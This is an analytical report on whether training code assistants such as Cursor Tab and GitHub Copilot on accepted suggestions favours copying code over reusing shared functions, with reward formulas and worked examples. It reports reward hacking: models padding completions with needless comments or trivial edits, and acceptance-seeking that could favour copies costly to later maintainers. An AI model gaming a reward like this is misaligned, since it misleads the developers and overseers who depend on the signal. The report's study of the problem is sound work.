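# Does training code assistants on accepted suggestions favour duplicated code over shared abstractions?

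## What is the worry about rewarding accepted suggestions?

A code assistant, such as GitHub Copilot or Cursor, is software that writes or edits code for a developer. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Its maker can record what developers do with each suggestion and use that record to train the model further, so that it produces more of what developers accept.

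The worry is that developers decide within seconds whether to accept a piece of code, while the effects of how it fits into the rest of the program appear over months or years. If a second copy of some logic looks just as good at the moment of decision as reusing the first, training on that decision does nothing to steer the model towards reuse. If the copy looks slightly better, or is easier to approve, the training steers the model towards copying.

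### Suggestions, agents and rewards

One of the two main ways assistants offer code is the inline suggestion, which appears in the editor while the developer types. *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, a documentation page for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, describes dimmed text at the cursor that the developer accepts by pressing Tab or dismisses by pressing Escape. For example, a developer who types the first line of a function may see the whole body appear in grey. The acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that developers accept.

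A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as adding a feature that lets customers return part of an order, while the developer does other work. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent can study a repository (the store of a project's code), change the code on a separate branch, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that others review before it joins the project. Agents have overtaken inline suggestions in at least one large product, the code editor Cursor. Its co-founder Truell reported in *The third era of AI software development* in early 2026 that Cursor had twice as many agent users as users of its Tab suggestions. A year earlier, Tab users had outnumbered agent users by about two and a half to one. Keeping an agent's edits or merging its pull request is the closest equivalent to accepting a suggestion by pressing Tab. It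 usually takes longer, but the reviewer still judges a single change before anyone has had to maintain it.

A reward is a number that a training process assigns to a model's output and teaches the model to increase. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe such a process for Cursor's inline suggestions in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. A suggestion earns a positive reward if the developer accepts it and a negative reward if the developer rejects it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-reward suggestions more likely. Acceptance training is any tuning that changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make acceptance more likely.

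Developers may have very little time to judge a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method in which the editor reports an acceptance when the developer presses Tab. It reports a rejection if the developer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

### Three ways to write one rule

Suppose that the checkout code of an online shop contains this calculation, twelve lines long:

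```
discount = 0
if order.total >= 100:
    discount = order.total * 0.10
elif order.total >= 50:
    discount = order.total * 0.05
if customer.is_member:
    discount = discount + order.total * 0.02
if order.is_first_purchase:
    discount = discount + order.total * 0.05
if discount > 40:
    discount = 40
discount = round(discount, 2)
```

A developer is now writing the refund module. To refund the right amount, the module has to work out what discount the customer received, so it needs the same rule. The assistant can supply that rule in three ways.

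The assistant can COPY, which means writing the twelve lines again inside the refund module. The model generates the lines piece by piece rather than pasting them, sometimes reproducing code from its input files and sometimes writing the rule afresh. Either way, the program then contains the rule twice.

If someone has already put the calculation into a function, a named block of code that other code can run, the assistant can call it in one line, such as `discount = order_discount(order, customer)`. To do this, the assistant must be able to see the function. According to the Visual Studio Code documentation, Copilot's inline suggestions draw on the current file and the other files open in the editor. A function in a closed file may therefore go unused because the model never received it, though an agent can search the repository.

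Or it can EXTRACT. If the twelve lines are in the middle of the checkout code, where nothing else can call them, the assistant can move them into a new function, `order_discount`, and call it from both the checkout and the refund module. This changes checkout code that already works and that the developer was not thinking about.

After CALL or EXTRACT, the shop has an abstraction, which is a single function that several places use instead of each having its own copy. Part of EXTRACT reorganises the checkout without changing what customers pay. This is an example of refactoring, which *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) defines as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify without changing its observable behaviour.

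Extraction is the standard remedy for duplication. In *Bad Smells in Code*, Fowler and Beck list duplicated code first among the signs that a program needs restructuring. For the simplest case, they recommend extracting the shared code and calling it from both places. Where the two places have little to do with each other, as checkout and refunds might, they also call for deciding whether the rule belongs in one of the two or in a third module that both should use, a choice that requires knowing the program well.

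Researchers call a piece of code that is identical or similar to another a code clone, and they sort clones into four types. Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, give the standard definitions, which the shop can illustrate:

| Type | Difference from the original | In the refund module |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Only spacing, layout or comments | The same twelve lines under a new comment |
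| Type 2 | Names and fixed values as well | `order` has become `returned_order` |
| Type 3 | Some lines added, removed or changed | The first-purchase bonus is missing |
| Type 4 | Different text that does the same job | A table of thresholds replaces the chain of conditions |

The boundaries of Types 3 and 4 are vague because researchers disagree about how similar two pieces of code must be. Svajlenko and Roy note that very few detection tools look for Type 4. This limits any count of duplication in model-written code, since a model that writes the discount rule from scratch can leave a duplicate that a text-matching tool will miss.

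### What the developer judges and what comes later

The usual argument against copying code is "don't repeat yourself", a principle from the programmers Hunt and Thomas. Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2016) explain in *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* that the principle exists because changing one element of a program should not force changes in others.

The copied discount rule works when the developer accepts it. Refunds are correct, the tests pass, and the developer has saved some typing. Six months later the shop raises the maximum discount from 40 to 60, and a colleague who has never opened the refund module changes only the checkout code. A member who then spends 500 gets a discount of 60 and pays 440. When they return the goods, the refund module still applies the old maximum of 40 and pays back 460. The shop loses 20 on every such return until somebody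 finds the cause. With a shared function, the colleague would have changed both calculations in one edit.

Fowler and Beck use the term "shotgun surgery" for the general pattern, in which one change in the rules requires many small edits in scattered places and it is easy to miss one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* that parallel copies gradually diverge without anyone noticing, and that everyone who later works on the program, human or agent, has more code to read. Every test can still pass despite all of these problems.

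The mismatch is one of scope as well as time. The developer judges an edit to the refund module, but how much work that edit causes later depends on the checkout code, which may not be on the screen, and on colleagues who may not have joined the company yet. In *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) described this early on as a conflict of incentives between suggestion algorithms, which are designed to offer whatever developers are most likely to accept, and the people who maintain a program, who want as little code to read as possible. They write that the work of merging the copies "is left to future maintainers". Their company, GitClear, sells tools for analysing code and so has a commercial interest in the problem, though the argument does not depend on that. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a study of how programmers work with language models, similarly conjectures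 that a broad shift towards code that is correct but harder to maintain could move effort from writing the code to the teams who extend it later.

The same problem arises outside programming when models are trained on human feedback. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback given at the moment of interaction trains a model towards whatever earns immediate approval. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain that the value of an assistant's output often lies in its consequences, which a person rating it on the spot has to predict. They call this predicted value the foresight value and distinguish it from the hindsight value, which takes account of what happens afterwards. Training on foresight value rewards the model for raising people's expectations, whether or not the outcomes improve.

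The parallel with code is good but incomplete. Liang and colleagues are concerned with advice that makes users too optimistic, such as a shopping assistant that exaggerates what a product can do. The copied discount rule works, and the developer can see it in full, so there is no exaggeration. Hindsight would also help less than it does for a shopper, because the colleague who later overlooks the second copy is often not the developer who accepted the suggestion. Even with perfect foresight, a developer might accept the copy if someone else will have to deal with the problems it causes. A model that gained more acceptances by creating such problems would be an example of reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that doesn't serve its purpose. This can happen without any intent on the model's part if the reward is an imperfect measure of that purpose.

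COPY is sometimes the right choice, however. Suppose a customer bought goods priced at 500 the week before the maximum discount rose, paid 460, and returned them a week after the rise. A shared function with the new maximum would calculate a discount of 60 and refund 440, which is 20 too little, while the stale copy in the refund module would correctly refund 460. To handle such cases, the shared function would need to know the date of the order, then perhaps the country, then whether a promotion was running, until it became too complicated to follow. The programmer Metz argues in *The Wrong Abstraction* that "duplication is far cheaper than the wrong abstraction". A reward that punished every copy would therefore also be wrong.

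### Five links

The full claim is that training on accepted suggestions favours duplicated code, that this does harm, and that it explains how codebases have changed since assistants arrived. The claim depends on five steps, any of which could be wrong.

1. *Companies use acceptance as a reward.* They might record it only to see how a product is doing. They might also use it to train a display filter, a separate model that decides whether a suggestion appears and leaves the model that wrote it unchanged. A filter can hide the twelve copied lines but cannot turn them into a call. For agents, it is a further question whether merged pull requests feed into training at all.

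2. *Maximising acceptance changes the output, and changes it towards copies.* A model can raise its acceptance rate by offering nothing when the odds are poor. It can also offer less at a time, and a call to `order_discount` is one line where the copy is twelve, so the pressure could even favour CALL wherever a suitable function exists. EXTRACT looks more vulnerable, since it asks for approval of changes to the checkout from someone whose mind is on refunds.

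3. *Developers accept duplication readily.* The training passes on whatever developers prefer. A team that turned down every needless copy would be teaching the model to avoid them. What counts is a comparison: whether the same developer, at the same point in the work, would take the copy as readily as the call. That depends partly on whether the developer knows that the checkout already contains the rule.

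4. *Duplication costs more later.* The comparison here is with the abstraction that would have replaced the copy, which has costs of its own. Wagner and colleagues describe a continuing dispute among researchers over how harmful clones are. A copied rule that never changes again may cost next to nothing, and if most copies are like that, a model's taste for them hardly matters.

5. *The observed rise in duplication comes from this training.* Copies have other possible sources. Models learn from existing code, which people had been copying long before assistants appeared. An assistant that receives only the open files cannot call a function it has no sight of. Agents produce code faster than people can check it. Each of these could fill a codebase with duplicates even if nobody had ever trained a model on acceptance, so a rise in duplication after assistants came into use does not by itself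 point to the reward.

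## How does acceptance become a training signal?

A company can use its record of which suggestions developers accept in four ways, only one of which directly changes what the model writes. Suppose the assistant in the refund module could produce either the twelve copied lines or the one-line call to `order_discount`.

| Use of the record | What it controls | What happens in the refund module |
|---|---|---|
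| Display filter | Whether a suggestion appears | The developer sees the copy or sees nothing |
| Ranking | Which of several candidates appears | The developer sees whichever of the copy and the call has the higher predicted acceptance |
| Reward | The model's weights | The model becomes more or less likely to write such copies for everyone |
| Product metric | Which finished model the company releases | The developer gets the model that did best in a trial, whatever its habits |

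A company that builds many candidate models and keeps releasing the one with the best acceptance rate selects for acceptance, even if it never trains a model on that metric. Selection shapes the model less precisely than a reward does, because the company can choose only among the models it has already built.

### Filtering and ranking

The best-known display filter was in early GitHub Copilot. In *copilot internals*, the programmer Thakkar took apart the code of the Copilot extension and found a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. It used eleven features, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the probability was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Jackson and colleagues, who describe this filter as the alternative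 to their own method, did not know what GitHub had trained it to predict, but their best guess was the chance that the developer would accept the suggestion.

According to Thakkar's reading of the code, the extension calculated the score before it contacted the language model, and sent no request if the score was low. A filter at that point can learn that developers rarely want help after a closing bracket, but it cannot favour a suggestion that calls a function over one that copies code, because no suggestion exists yet. GitHub later reported in *Smarter, more efficient coding* that a more sophisticated version of the filter had raised the acceptance rate by 6% in relative terms.

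In *AI Code Completion* (2025), JetBrains, which makes programming editors, describes a filter that does examine the suggestion. The company trained this 2.5-megabyte model on anonymised logs of which suggestions developers accepted and cancelled, and gave an acceptance less weight the more the developer then changed the code. The model's inputs include whether a suggestion repeats itself or resembles the surrounding lines. In trials, the filter raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40%, although the model that wrote the suggestions did not change. A rising acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that the model writing the suggestions has been trained to please developers.

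Ranking by predicted acceptance is harder to document. Thakkar found that Copilot requested one to three candidates from its model when suggesting code at the cursor, and ten when the developer opened a separate panel, but he describes no step that sorted them by predicted acceptance. Few people outside the companies could build such a ranker. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) says research on predicting acceptance is scarce partly because companies rarely release the usage logs it requires.

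### Cursor Tab's reward

The clearest case of acceptance used as a reward is Cursor's Tab model, which predicts the developer's next edit. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues explained that they had considered a separate filter for bad suggestions but decided to change the model so that it would stop producing them.

They illustrate the reward with a target. Suppose that Cursor wants to show a suggestion only when the developer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the probability of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

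```
0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)  =  0.75p − 0.25 + 0.25p  =  p − 0.25
```

The expected reward is positive exactly when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15. One with a 10% chance averages −0.15, so the model does better by making no suggestion. The same method works for any threshold *t*, with a reward of 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one.

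The code affects this sum only through *p*, so a second copy of the discount rule changes the reward only if it changes the developer's decision.

Jackson and colleagues write that the real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and the possibility that the model will jump to another place in the code and suggest more there, but they do not publish the formula. The treatment of size could determine whether training favours a copy or a call. If the reward grew with the number of accepted lines, it would favour the twelve-line copy over the one-line call even if developers accepted both equally often.

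### From reward to weights

To increase the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. A policy is the model's way of choosing an action in each situation, expressed as probabilities. The method lets the model vary its suggestions at random, observes what each one earns and adjusts the weights accordingly. The standard formula for the direction of the change is:

```
∇J = E[ R · ∇ log π(a | s) ]
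```

Here *s* is the state of the developer's code, and *a* is the action, either a particular suggestion or silence. π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gives to that action, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the action more probable. Multiplying by the reward *R* makes that change larger when the reward is large and reverses it when the reward is negative. E is the average over everything the model does, and *J* is the average reward, which the procedure increases.

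Suppose, for illustration, that developers in situations like the one in the refund module would accept a copy of the discount rule 50% of the time and a call to it 40% of the time.

| Action | Model's current probability | Chance of acceptance | Average reward | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | More probable |
| Call | 30% | 40% | 0.15 | Less probable |
| Nothing | 10% | None | 0 | Less probable |

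The model's average reward here is 0.195. Because the probabilities must add up to one, in the simplest version of the method an action becomes more likely only if its reward is above that average. The call therefore becomes rarer, even though developers accept it at a rate well above the 25% threshold. If training on this reward continued without any other restraint, the ten-point gap in acceptance would eventually lead the model to write the copy every time. If the two acceptance rates were swapped, the same procedure would drive out the copy instead, because it magnifies whatever preference developers have.

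Live use also makes it harder to compare duplicated code with a call to shared code directly. RLinf notes, in the account of its open-source version, that each request usually produces one response and one verdict. A developer who accepts the copy never sees the call that the model might have written instead, so the comparison has to be inferred from different suggestions shown to other developers in other files.

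### Why the data must be fresh

The formula averages over actions chosen by the current model. Once Cursor has updated the weights, the suggestions it has already collected come from the previous model, so the formula no longer applies to them exactly. In the example, a model that has gone from copying 60% of the time to 65% needs a new record of suggestions that reflects the new mixture.

Cursor releases a new version of its model to users, records which suggestions they accept, updates the weights and releases again. Jackson and colleagues report that rolling out a version and gathering the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so at least 25 million arrive during each cycle. If duplicated code causes trouble six months later, thousands of cycles have passed since the model was rewarded for it, and the trouble comes too late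 to affect that reward.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of use, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the increase in acceptance rate could have come from withholding suggestions that developers would have rejected. Neither figure measures whether the remaining suggestions changed in structure.

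RLinf could not fully reproduce the experiment because it lacked enough real users. Instead, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, graded each completion from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average grade from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a model about twenty times its size. This confirms that the training loop can work, but the small model learned the grading model's preferences rather than those of real users.

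### GitHub Copilot's route

GitHub writes in *The road to better completions* (2025) that it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. This does not necessarily mean that acceptances changed the model's weights. When GitHub revised its data policy in 2026, it said it had built its initial models from public data and hand-crafted code samples, and had started to add records of how Microsoft employees used Copilot only in the past year. The early optimisation was therefore probably done through the filter and the choice of which model to release.

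GitHub trained its 2025 completion model in three stages. The first was mid-training, in which a general model continues to learn from specialised material, here nearly ten million code repositories in more than 600 programming languages. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which used examples of the desired output to teach the model to fill the gap between the code before the cursor and the code after it. The third was reinforcement learning, which rewarded suggestions for quality (compiling and following the project's style), relevance (staying on task) and helpfulness (saving manual effort and preferring modern programming interfaces).

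Acceptance is not on that list, but the copied discount rule would still do well on every item because it compiles, matches the surrounding style, does what the refund module needs and saves typing. Replacing acceptance with a list of good qualities does not by itself teach a model to reuse code. GitHub's separate quality checks look for duplication, but GitHub describes the problem as a model repeating the text just before the cursor.

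GitHub used developers' decisions at the end, when it compared the new model with the old one on live users. It reported that the new model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and that developers accepted and kept 20% more characters. By then, GitHub had stopped relying on the acceptance rate alone because it had found that this favoured short, simple suggestions.

Next edit suggestions, which propose changes near the cursor as well as new code, have a similar history. Merchant and Hu, writing for GitHub, explain that the company first trained this model on pull requests. These contain only finished changes, and the model tended not to change code that a developer was still writing. GitHub then recorded internal volunteers' editing sessions and fine-tuned the model on those. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards from a large reasoning model that used written criteria. One criterion was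 that the proposed change should be easy to read on the screen, which makes it easier to approve but does not directly affect how the code fits into the rest of the program.

GitHub again used acceptance to decide which models to release. It tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and found none good enough to replace the model it had released in May. The model it released in November showed suggestions 24.5% less often than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 26.5% higher.

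### Acceptance at one remove

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), published in November by Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, is the fullest account of Copilot's training. It describes a single model that handles completions, nearby edits and distant edits. During reinforcement learning, each response receives a reward of 1 or 0. Rules reject responses that are malformed or that break code which previously compiled, and a language model scores the rest against fourteen criteria, including correctness, necessity and fit with the developer's recent edits. A response that proposes an edit normally needs a score of at least 0.8 to receive a 1.

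The teams used developers' past keystrokes to tune the judge, although no keystroke enters that calculation directly. They collected editing situations in which they knew whether a developer had accepted or rejected a suggestion, and compared those outcomes with the judge's verdicts. A coding agent then rewrote the judge's instructions to make its verdicts match the outcomes more closely. Over 24 rounds, the judge's false negatives fell by 8.4% and its false positives by 1.1%. A preference that developers share can therefore reach the model's weights through the judge's instructions and the reward. That preference is filtered, however, because the judge also has to apply criteria that no developer was thinking about when pressing Tab. This counts as acceptance training under the broad definition, but it is a much weaker form than Cursor's.

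Acceptance figures also influenced the reward, although the teams had not rewarded acceptance directly. In one trial, they replaced Copilot's separate completion model with an earlier version of the new model, and accepted suggestions per user fell by 22%. The teams suspected that some completions were too short or unfinished, so they added training examples of longer ones and a second judge that reduced the reward to 0 if a completion was less complete than the reference answer. The average insertion grew from 38 characters to 59.

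The same engineers also wrote a limited rule against duplication. As they added completion examples, the model began to repeat the line above the cursor or a larger block of preceding code. The rule marked a repeated preceding line as invalid, and the response then received no reward. One test case involving duplication still failed in every version of the final model that they evaluated, but they judged the effect to be small and released the model. The rule would not catch a discount calculation copied from the checkout into the refund module, because it applies only to code next to the insertion.

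### How common is acceptance training in 2026?

Jackson and colleagues called their approach unusual in 2025, saying that most providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label outputs. Later publications from other makers largely support them. In *Mellum*, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) describe JetBrains' completion models, whose last stage of training uses pairs of good and bad suggestions. In their summary, they attribute these preferences to "feedback from real-world scenarios", but the labels came from a language model that scored sample outputs. JetBrains uses the acceptance rate to see how the models perform in its products. For Python, the rate was 34% with a cloud model similar to the published ones and 26% with a much smaller model running on the developer's own machine.

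*Diff Diffusion* (2026) likewise reports acceptance as a result. In a live trial, its edit-prediction model had about the same acceptance rate as a conventional model and raised accepted lines per user by 9.6%. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), academic researchers who apply reinforcement learning to code completion mostly reward closeness to a reference answer, the usefulness of retrieved context, or preferences they construct from reference code, rather than acceptance.

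GitHub may be moving closer to Cursor's approach. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), it announced on 25 March a policy that lets it train its models, from 24 April, on data from individual subscribers who do not opt out, including the outputs they accepted or modified. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub says that data from Microsoft employees had already increased acceptance rates in several languages.

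The policy does not specify how GitHub uses these records in training, and the method affects what the model learns. If GitHub fine-tuned a model only on suggestions that developers had accepted, the model would learn to produce more suggestions like them. This would also be acceptance training, even without a numerical reward. If GitHub trained the model on the code as developers left it after their corrections, the model would learn from those corrections, so a developer who replaced the twelve copied lines with a call would be teaching it to reuse code.

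For coding agents, the premise that acceptance drives training is weaker still. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that companies train models like Composer, Cursor's agent model, mainly in simulated coding environments. The research group at JetBrains says that running tests is the most common source of reward for coding tasks, and notes that code can pass its tests without being correct. Tests of the refund module would pass with either the copy or the call, so a model trained on test results could learn to copy without any developer having approved it.

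Cursor has since added live responses from users to Composer's training, so developers' judgements now also contribute to an agent's reward. It is unclear whether merged pull requests play the same role at GitHub. GitHub's list of the data it may use for training includes interactions with chat and inline suggestions, but not the decision to merge an agent's work.

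## What does maximising acceptance make a model prefer?

Training on accepted suggestions amplifies whatever preferences developers have, and few researchers have tested which suggestions this reward favours. The most direct experiment used data from 2022 and measured the length of the favoured suggestions, rather than whether they duplicated code.

### A test on early Copilot data

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) studied 535 programmers who had agreed to share their GitHub Copilot usage records. They accepted 33,523 of the 168,807 suggestions Copilot showed them, or about one in five. Continuing to type counted as a rejection.

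The main purpose of the study was to build a better display filter. Showing a suggestion costs the developer the time to check it, and it pays off only if the developer accepts it and then spends less time fixing it than writing the code would have taken. Under some simplifying assumptions, a suggestion is worth showing when its chance of acceptance *p* satisfies:

```
p  >  (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − fixing time)
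```

Suppose that checking takes 4 seconds, waiting 1, writing the code by hand 40 and fixing the suggestion 10. The threshold is then 5/30, or about 17%. The formula includes only time spent on the current task. It omits the time a colleague later spends working out why refunds are wrong, so even a filter that applied the formula perfectly would not account for the extra work a second copy causes.

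In practice the researchers could not estimate most of these times. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so they relied on the chance of acceptance alone. Their filter first uses a model to predict from the existing code, before Copilot generates anything, whether a suggestion is worth requesting. Where that model can't settle the question, a second one evaluates the finished suggestion. On the recorded data, the filter could hide a quarter of the suggestions shown, and programmers would have rejected 95% of those hidden. GitHub later built a minimal version of the filter into Copilot.

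In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), a longer version of the paper, Mozannar and colleagues then tested what would happen if the predicted chance of acceptance decided which suggestion to show. They trained a model to predict acceptance from the prompt and the suggestion, without information about the rest of the session. Given a random accepted suggestion and a random rejected one, the model scored the accepted one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

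The researchers took their candidates from HumanEval, a collection of 164 small Python problems. Each problem comes with a correct solution and a docstring, which describes what the function should do. The researchers cut each solution off at every possible point, so the candidates ranged from the first token (a word or part of a word) to the complete solution. They then checked which candidate scored highest.

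When the prompt already contained some code, the highest-scoring candidate ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, compared with about 33 if the endings had been evenly spread. For at least 40 problems, the highest-scoring candidate was only the first token. In the refund module, that would mean suggesting only the word `discount`. When the prompt contained only the docstring, there was no such bias towards short candidates.

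The researchers point out two limitations. The acceptance model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had selected to show, so its preference for short ones may partly reflect how Copilot works. It also used embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a piece of text, which may introduce biases that fine-tuning a language model on acceptance would not. In the paper's appendix, single-character suggestions are among those programmers were most likely to reject, so some of the very short suggestions that the acceptance model scored highest may be ones developers would not have wanted.

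Later work has sometimes overstated this result. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites the study as finding that optimising the acceptance rate produces shorter and typically less useful suggestions. But the experiment ranked pieces of existing solutions and did not train a code-writing model on acceptance. It also had no pair of candidates that compared duplicated code with a call to a shared function. The study is early evidence that an acceptance reward can favour fragments, but it does not show whether one favours duplication.

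### Short suggestions, silence and padding

Maximising acceptance probably favours short suggestions, because longer ones have more lines that could be wrong. If each line has a 95% chance of being what the developer wants, independently of the others, a one-line suggestion is entirely right 95% of the time and a twelve-line suggestion only 54% of the time. A developer who accepts only entirely right suggestions will accept the short one far more often, even though the long one would save more typing.

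This fits GitHub's explanation that it stopped relying on the acceptance rate alone because doing so could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". GitHub gave no measurements of the effect.

At other companies, longer suggestions were not always accepted less often. Developers at Meta accepted single-line and multi-line suggestions at about the same rate, 29%, according to *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024). *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reproduces rates for a Google tool of 25% for single lines and 34% for multiple lines. These averages don't establish how length affects acceptance, because a tool may offer several lines only where it is likely to get them right. A fair comparison would show developers short and long suggestions at the same points in the same code.

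A model can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions, as Cursor Tab may have done. GitHub reported that its May 2025 model for next edit suggestions showed 18.8% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 23.2% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions again stayed about the same. The April model had shown 17.9% more suggestions and still raised the acceptance rate by 10%, which suggests that its suggestions had improved.

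Correcting for short suggestions can push a model too far towards long ones. In an early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning, its completion model over-optimised for longer completions and filled them with comments. GitHub recognised this as reward hacking and added penalties for unnecessary commentary. Cursor has also had to deal with reward hacking in Composer, its agent model.

The pressure for length produced the padding comments, not the pressure for acceptance. *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?* (2024), a study of Copilot, Tabnine and CodeGeeX, found that comments and text strings had the lowest acceptance rates of the common kinds of suggestion, so pressure for acceptance alone would probably have reduced the number of comments. The distinction matters for the discount rule because the copy is twelve times as long as the call.

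### The discount rule under an acceptance reward

Under Cursor's simplified formula, a suggestion with a chance of acceptance *p* earns an average reward of *p* − 0.25. To apply the formula to the three ways of supplying the discount rule, the report uses the chances of acceptance below, which are assumed, not measured.

| Option | Assumed chance of acceptance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.60 | 0.35 |
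| CALL | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| EXTRACT | 0.30 | 0.05 |

CALL gets the highest chance of acceptance here because a developer can check one line quickly and the function's name explains what it does. EXTRACT gets the lowest because it changes checkout code that already works. In the earlier illustration of policy gradients, the copy was instead ten points ahead of the call, and both orders are plausible.

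The three options are never all available together, because CALL requires an existing function and EXTRACT applies only when nobody has written one. The table below separates these cases and changes some of the assumed chances.

| Situation | COPY | CALL | EXTRACT | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function exists | 0.35 | 0.45 | Not needed | CALL |
| The function exists, but developers distrust a name they don't know, so CALL falls to 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Not needed | COPY |
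| No function exists | 0.35 | Impossible | 0.05 | COPY |
| No function exists, but the developer is already tidying the checkout, so EXTRACT rises to 0.65 | 0.35 | Impossible | 0.40 | EXTRACT |
| No function exists, and every chance is half as high | 0.05 | Impossible | −0.10 | COPY |

The threshold of 0.25 lowers every reward equally, so it affects only whether an option beats showing nothing, not how the options rank. The last row, which halves the assumed chances of acceptance, matters because those chances are rather high compared with real products. *NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at the Chinese company Ant Group accepted 43.44% of suggested edits. Copilot users in 2022 accepted about a fifth of the suggestions they saw. With the chances halved, EXTRACT earns less than showing nothing, so training would teach the model never to offer it in that situation.

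The assumed 0.30 for EXTRACT may be wrong, but there is some evidence that developers are warier of changes far from where they are working. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a Copilot feature that proposes edits anywhere in the current file. In a live trial, developers rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones, partly because the editor can show only a short excerpt of a change several screens away.

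Microsoft then trained the model further, rewarding it when the place it proposed was close to where the developer's cursor went next. Rejections fell, so a company can change how likely developers are to accept distant edits. But this reward would do little for EXTRACT, because a developer writing the refund module doesn't plan to visit the checkout. A model that learns to predict the developer's next move will learn not to propose going there.

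Extraction is also harder to get accepted because it takes three edits, one for the new function and one for the call in each module. Copilot's current inline model can put edits to several files in one response, and the editor offers them one after another. If the developer has an independent 67% chance of accepting each edit, the chance of accepting all three is 0.67³, or about 30%. Accepting only some of the edits can be worse than accepting none. A developer who accepts the new function and the refund call but dismisses the checkout edit ends up with the rule in both the new function and the checkout module.

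Responses with that many edits are uncommon. The final model in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* averaged 1.4 edits per response on one of Microsoft's offline tests. During earlier fine-tuning, the teams aimed for about 1.3 because versions that proposed more edits also produced more invalid ones, so this limit on extraction doesn't come from what developers accept.

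The teams also tried to encourage more edits directly by adding up to 0.2 to the reward for a good response with several edits and subtracting up to 0.1 for a response with only one. The median number of edits per response rose slightly, from 1.33 to 1.41, but the models padded their responses with meaningless edits such as trivial comments. The proportion of suggestions that a judging model predicted developers would accept fell from 34.4% to 30.7%. The comparison is rough, with only nine versions in each group and other differences between them, but it suggests that a bonus for editing several places is a poor way to encourage extraction, since adding a comment is much easier than reorganising the checkout.

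### What happens when size counts

A reward that grows with length could reverse the ranking of COPY and CALL. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, give an explicit reward of this kind for ordinary text, based on the time a suggestion saves. If *L* is the length of the suggestion, α the cost of reading each unit of it and β the fixed cost of glancing at it, the reward is:

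```
accepted:   (1 − α) · L − β
ignored:        −α · L − β
average:    (p − α) · L − β
```

The last line has the same form as Cursor's simplified reward, multiplied by length. With α = 0.25, β = 0 and length counted in lines, the copy of the discount rule scores 12 × 0.35 = 4.20, and the call scores 1 × 0.45 = 0.45. The copy would still score higher unless its chance of acceptance fell below about 29%. Jackson and colleagues did not publish the size adjustment, so we cannot tell from the simple formula which of the two Cursor's training favours.

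Rewarding longer accepted suggestions is reasonable for text messages, where a longer correct suggestion saves more typing. For code, this reward overstates the saving when a shorter solution exists. A developer who accepts a twelve-line copy instead of calling an existing function appears to have saved twelve lines of typing, but the call would have taken only one line.

A reward that ignores length can still favour long copies, because an assistant can suggest them in pieces. Copilot's suggestions averaged just under two lines in *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?*, so developers are more likely to see a twelve-line copy in pieces than as a single block. Once the developer has accepted `discount = 0` and the first condition, the following lines are easy to predict. If each of the twelve lines has a 90% chance of acceptance, each earns 0.65 on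 average, or 7.80 in total. A call to the shared function earns only 0.45, because it completes the task in one suggestion.

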